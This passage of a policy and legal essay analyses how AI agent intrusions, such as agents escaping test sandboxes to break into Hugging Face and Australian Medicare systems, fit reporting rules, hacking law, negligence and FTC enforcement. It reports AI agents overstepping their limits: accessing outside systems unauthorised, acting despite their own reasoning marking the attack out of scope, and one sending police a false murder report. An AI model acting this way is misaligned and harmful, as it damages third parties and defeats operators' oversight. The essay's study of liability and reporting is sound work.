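The deadlines run from 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. OpenAI told the public the next day, so none of them would have sped up disclosure. They would have mattered more in the Medicare case, but that intrusion was even less likely to qualify as reportable, since it did little damage and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI.

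None of the three duties requires the developer to tell the victim, either. They exist to inform regulators, who might pass on a warning. A law designed mainly to protect victims would need a lower reporting threshold, such as any unauthorised access to someone else's system. It would also need to require a simple first notice of which system was involved and when, though the full explanation could follow weeks later.

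### Reporting plans in Washington

The US government has begun to define incidents more broadly, though so far only in voluntary guidance. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has set. The guidance also covers near-misses.

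This definition doesn't require anyone to die or lose $1 billion. It would cover the Hugging Face attack, and probably the Medicare break-in. It also includes unauthorised messages and financial transactions, so it would cover some of the trouble agents can cause without hacking. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, and RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that Claude also sent Philadelphia police a false murder report.

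The guidance excludes actions caused by prompt injection because it counts the attacker's text as an instruction. That makes sense for engineers who want to know why an agent misbehaved, but a reporting law should also cover hijacked agents, since the owner of the damaged system needs the warning just as much in those cases.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is considering whether to require reporting. It said in October that notifying victims and repairing the harm were "not optional", but RMF24 notes that it named no penalty. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Clayton telling developers whose products hack websites, "you are responsible".

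Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, is in charge of the protocols AI companies would use to report incidents to the government. According to Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*, the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day deadline for its report. The report would therefore be due on 12 February 2027. Michael described progress on national standards at a meeting on 12 November, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* noted afterwards that the administration had announced no mandatory requirements.

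Congress may act first. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her transparency and audit bill with Jay Obernolte. The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents, override only state laws that are less strict, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

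She may be able to, because Democrats will control both chambers from January. But they hold 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 normally needed to end debate, and Trump could veto the bill. A version with no Republican support would be hard to pass. Under the change on state laws, if Congress adopted a 72-hour deadline and a broad definition, that rule might replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state with a stricter rule could keep it.

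### Whether an agent's break-in is a crime

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its most relevant offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what the authorisation allows, and obtaining information. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents permission to read Hugging Face's private code, so most of this offence is easy to show, but it is harder to prove that the access was intentional.

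Johnson (2026) notes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. When a criminal sends an agent to steal from a cloud vault, the criminal's intent is enough. But in July, no one at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or knew that the agents were inside its systems.

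Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports would make them read something like a criminal indictment. The comparison has some force because companies can be criminally liable for what employees do in the course of their work. The agents' written reasoning even identified the attack as out of scope. A court can attribute an employee's intent to the company, but Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that no court has yet considered how to establish intent when a program causes the intrusion.

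Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't bring a CFAA charge under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, thinks a charge becomes more plausible with each incident, because a developer can no longer claim not to know what its agents might do.

Kajunju's argument seems better suited to proving carelessness. A company may know that its agents could break into something without intending them to break into any particular computer. Prosecutors could try to overcome this problem by arguing wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed a warning in June, but that looks more like poor judgement than a deliberate attempt to avoid learning about an attack on another company.

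Prosecutors might also use the CFAA offence of recklessly causing damage. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that it could apply to a company that switches off a model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to an outside network. But the statute covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage", so prosecutors would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

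Case law on AI agents gives only limited guidance. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon using customers' own accounts. An early ruling favoured Amazon, as Mondaq describes, but a later decision favoured Perplexity. Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that the court considered the user, not the AI tool, to be accessing the site, but notes that this may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts the site's servers. In the Hugging Face case, there was no customer between OpenAI and Hugging Face. By analogy, OpenAI might be the "user" of its own agents, which would settle who accessed the system but not whether anyone intended to.

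The government has mostly focused on people who deliberately use AI to commit crimes. Trump's June order directed the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers illegally (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would pursue people who create models to commit crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026).

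*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to operators of AI agents. The bill would help in a case like July's only if it also let prosecutors prove something less than intent, such as recklessness about whether agents would escape. Bailey doubts that amending the law would help, because hacking laws are supposed to apply equally to any technology.

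### Negligence and consumer protection

Hugging Face or another victim could sue for negligence without proving intent. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused a foreseeable loss.

American courts sometimes explain "reasonable" with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden B was smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

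B < P × L

Suppose that blocking every route out of a sandbox would have cost $100,000, and that without this precaution there was a 5% chance of an intrusion costing $10 million. The expected loss of $500,000 exceeds the cost of the precaution, so skipping it would be negligent. Repeated incidents matter because each one makes it harder for a developer to argue that the chance of an intrusion was tiny.

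The facts of the July attack, such as OpenAI's quick restart of its tests, would give a plaintiff plenty of evidence. Anthropic would also have trouble explaining why nobody checked for internet access. California law bars companies that develop, modify or use an AI from escaping liability simply by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but they can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

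The size and type of the loss may be a bigger obstacle. In many states, negligence law gives little compensation for purely financial losses, and a victim such as Hugging Face would mainly claim the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. The CFAA lets victims sue for such costs if they reach $5,000 in a year, but they would again face the intent problem. The statute also does not allow claims for negligently designed software.

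A government that thinks these cases are too hard to win could impose strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence. The Future of Life Institute proposed this in 2023. Strict liability suits cases like July's, in which the developer alone controlled the agents. It is less suitable when a customer gives a commercial agent an administrator's login and ignores the warnings.

Regulators can also use consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and on 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. A company that had promised customers its tests were contained might have deceived them. To call the tests themselves unfair, the FTC would have to show substantial harm to consumers that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits.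 That is hard to show when the victim is another company and the agents took little customer data.

The FTC also can't normally fine a company for a first violation of this general rule. It usually seeks an order telling the company what to do, then fines the company if it breaks the order. With AI developers, an order might be more useful than a fine because it can require containment measures and outside checks for years.

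### Leniency for victims and for developers

On 13 November the White House task force urged regulators to be more lenient with organisations hit by AI-powered attacks for at least 12 months (Uren, 2026, *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*). It argued that older standards for punishing companies after a breach may be outdated, and that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect" on reporting.

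Liability relief is reasonable for a company whose defences were adequate until attackers got faster. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* quotes the task force as referring to organisations that recently had "reasonable protections in place". The case for relief is weaker when a company has left a working key in public code.

Uren supports the short-term relief but wants policy that also pushes organisations to adapt, for instance by giving them more freedom to experiment with AI defences. A regulator could make leniency conditional on a prompt report and a plan to fix the weakness. Otherwise, organisations may not improve much during the 12 months.

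Victims already have some reasons to expect better treatment. The FBI's September strategy promises to "pursue the actor, not the victim", according to Mondaq's *Declassified* (2026). A law known as CIRCIA will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but the agency was still working on the final rule in September. SC Media's *One report, many missions* argues that the law's protections should apply at every agency that receives a report, so that a company doesn't take on extra legal risk by informing one of them. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information was due to lapse in December.

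Accounts differ on whether the November leniency extends to developers. Uren and Geller describe relief for organisations under attack. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, says it was meant to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents, and calls this a shift from the administration's earlier threats. Bloomberg's source was an unnamed official describing a private meeting, so the published statement is better evidence of the policy. The ambiguity is still a problem, particularly because the FTC's chairman sits on the task force while his agency investigates the developers.

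Companies that are attacked shouldn't be treated the same as companies whose agents carry out the attack. Hugging Face could have protected its credentials better, but OpenAI created the agents and decided to test them. A company can also have both roles, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked its own research systems, so any leniency should depend on the company's role in the incident.

Leniency for developers that report their own incidents is still defensible, because nobody else may know what happened. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) cites The Next Web's criticism that reporting standards work only if companies report, and that the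 industry is unlikely to volunteer bad news.

Some arithmetic shows how leniency and punishment could work together. Suppose an incident will cost a developer $5 million in claims and lost business if it becomes public, and a concealed incident has a 20% chance of coming out. If the penalty for concealment is F, hiding the incident costs on average:

0.2 × ($5 million + F)

For a company that cares only about money, reporting an incident is cheaper than staying silent when the penalty for failing to report is more than $20 million. If leniency cut the cost of a reported incident to $2 million, a penalty above $5 million would be enough. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too low in both cases.

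Penalties should probably be lower for developers that report incidents quickly and much higher for those that conceal them. The reduction should apply to fines, not to compensation, because a developer that could avoid paying its victims by reporting an incident would have less reason to build a secure sandbox. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he opposed giving AI labs a "liability exemption", which he said they were seeking.

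### When the victim is in another country

The Medicare breach also showed how poorly these arrangements work across borders. The agent belonged to an American company and its victim was the Australian government, yet the company sent its warning to a public inbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Anthony Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay and the way the company had given notice. An Australian taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime, and the government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

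Australia and the United States are allies, so nobody mistook the intrusion for an act of war. A similar intrusion between the United States and China could be far more dangerous. Hugging Face didn't know for days whose AI agents had attacked it, and part of the attack came from someone else's hijacked machine. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company this way, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect the US government.

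After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Reuters and Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel would let either government warn the other that a company had lost control of its AI agents, and say which machines to block.

The government could send the warning only once it knew of the incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about four weeks after documenting the breach to tell anyone outside the company, which would be far too long during an international crisis. The channel therefore depends on companies in both countries reporting quickly to their own governments.

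The receiving government would also have to believe the message. A state caught spying could falsely blame a runaway agent, so a state that really had lost control of one might not be believed. Sharing logs would help show what the agent was trying to do, but logs can also reveal how a country's best models work and what weaknesses those models have found. Officials would probably have to agree in advance to share only a small set of evidence, such as the times of the attack, the addresses it came from and the credentials the agent used, so that they gave away little else.
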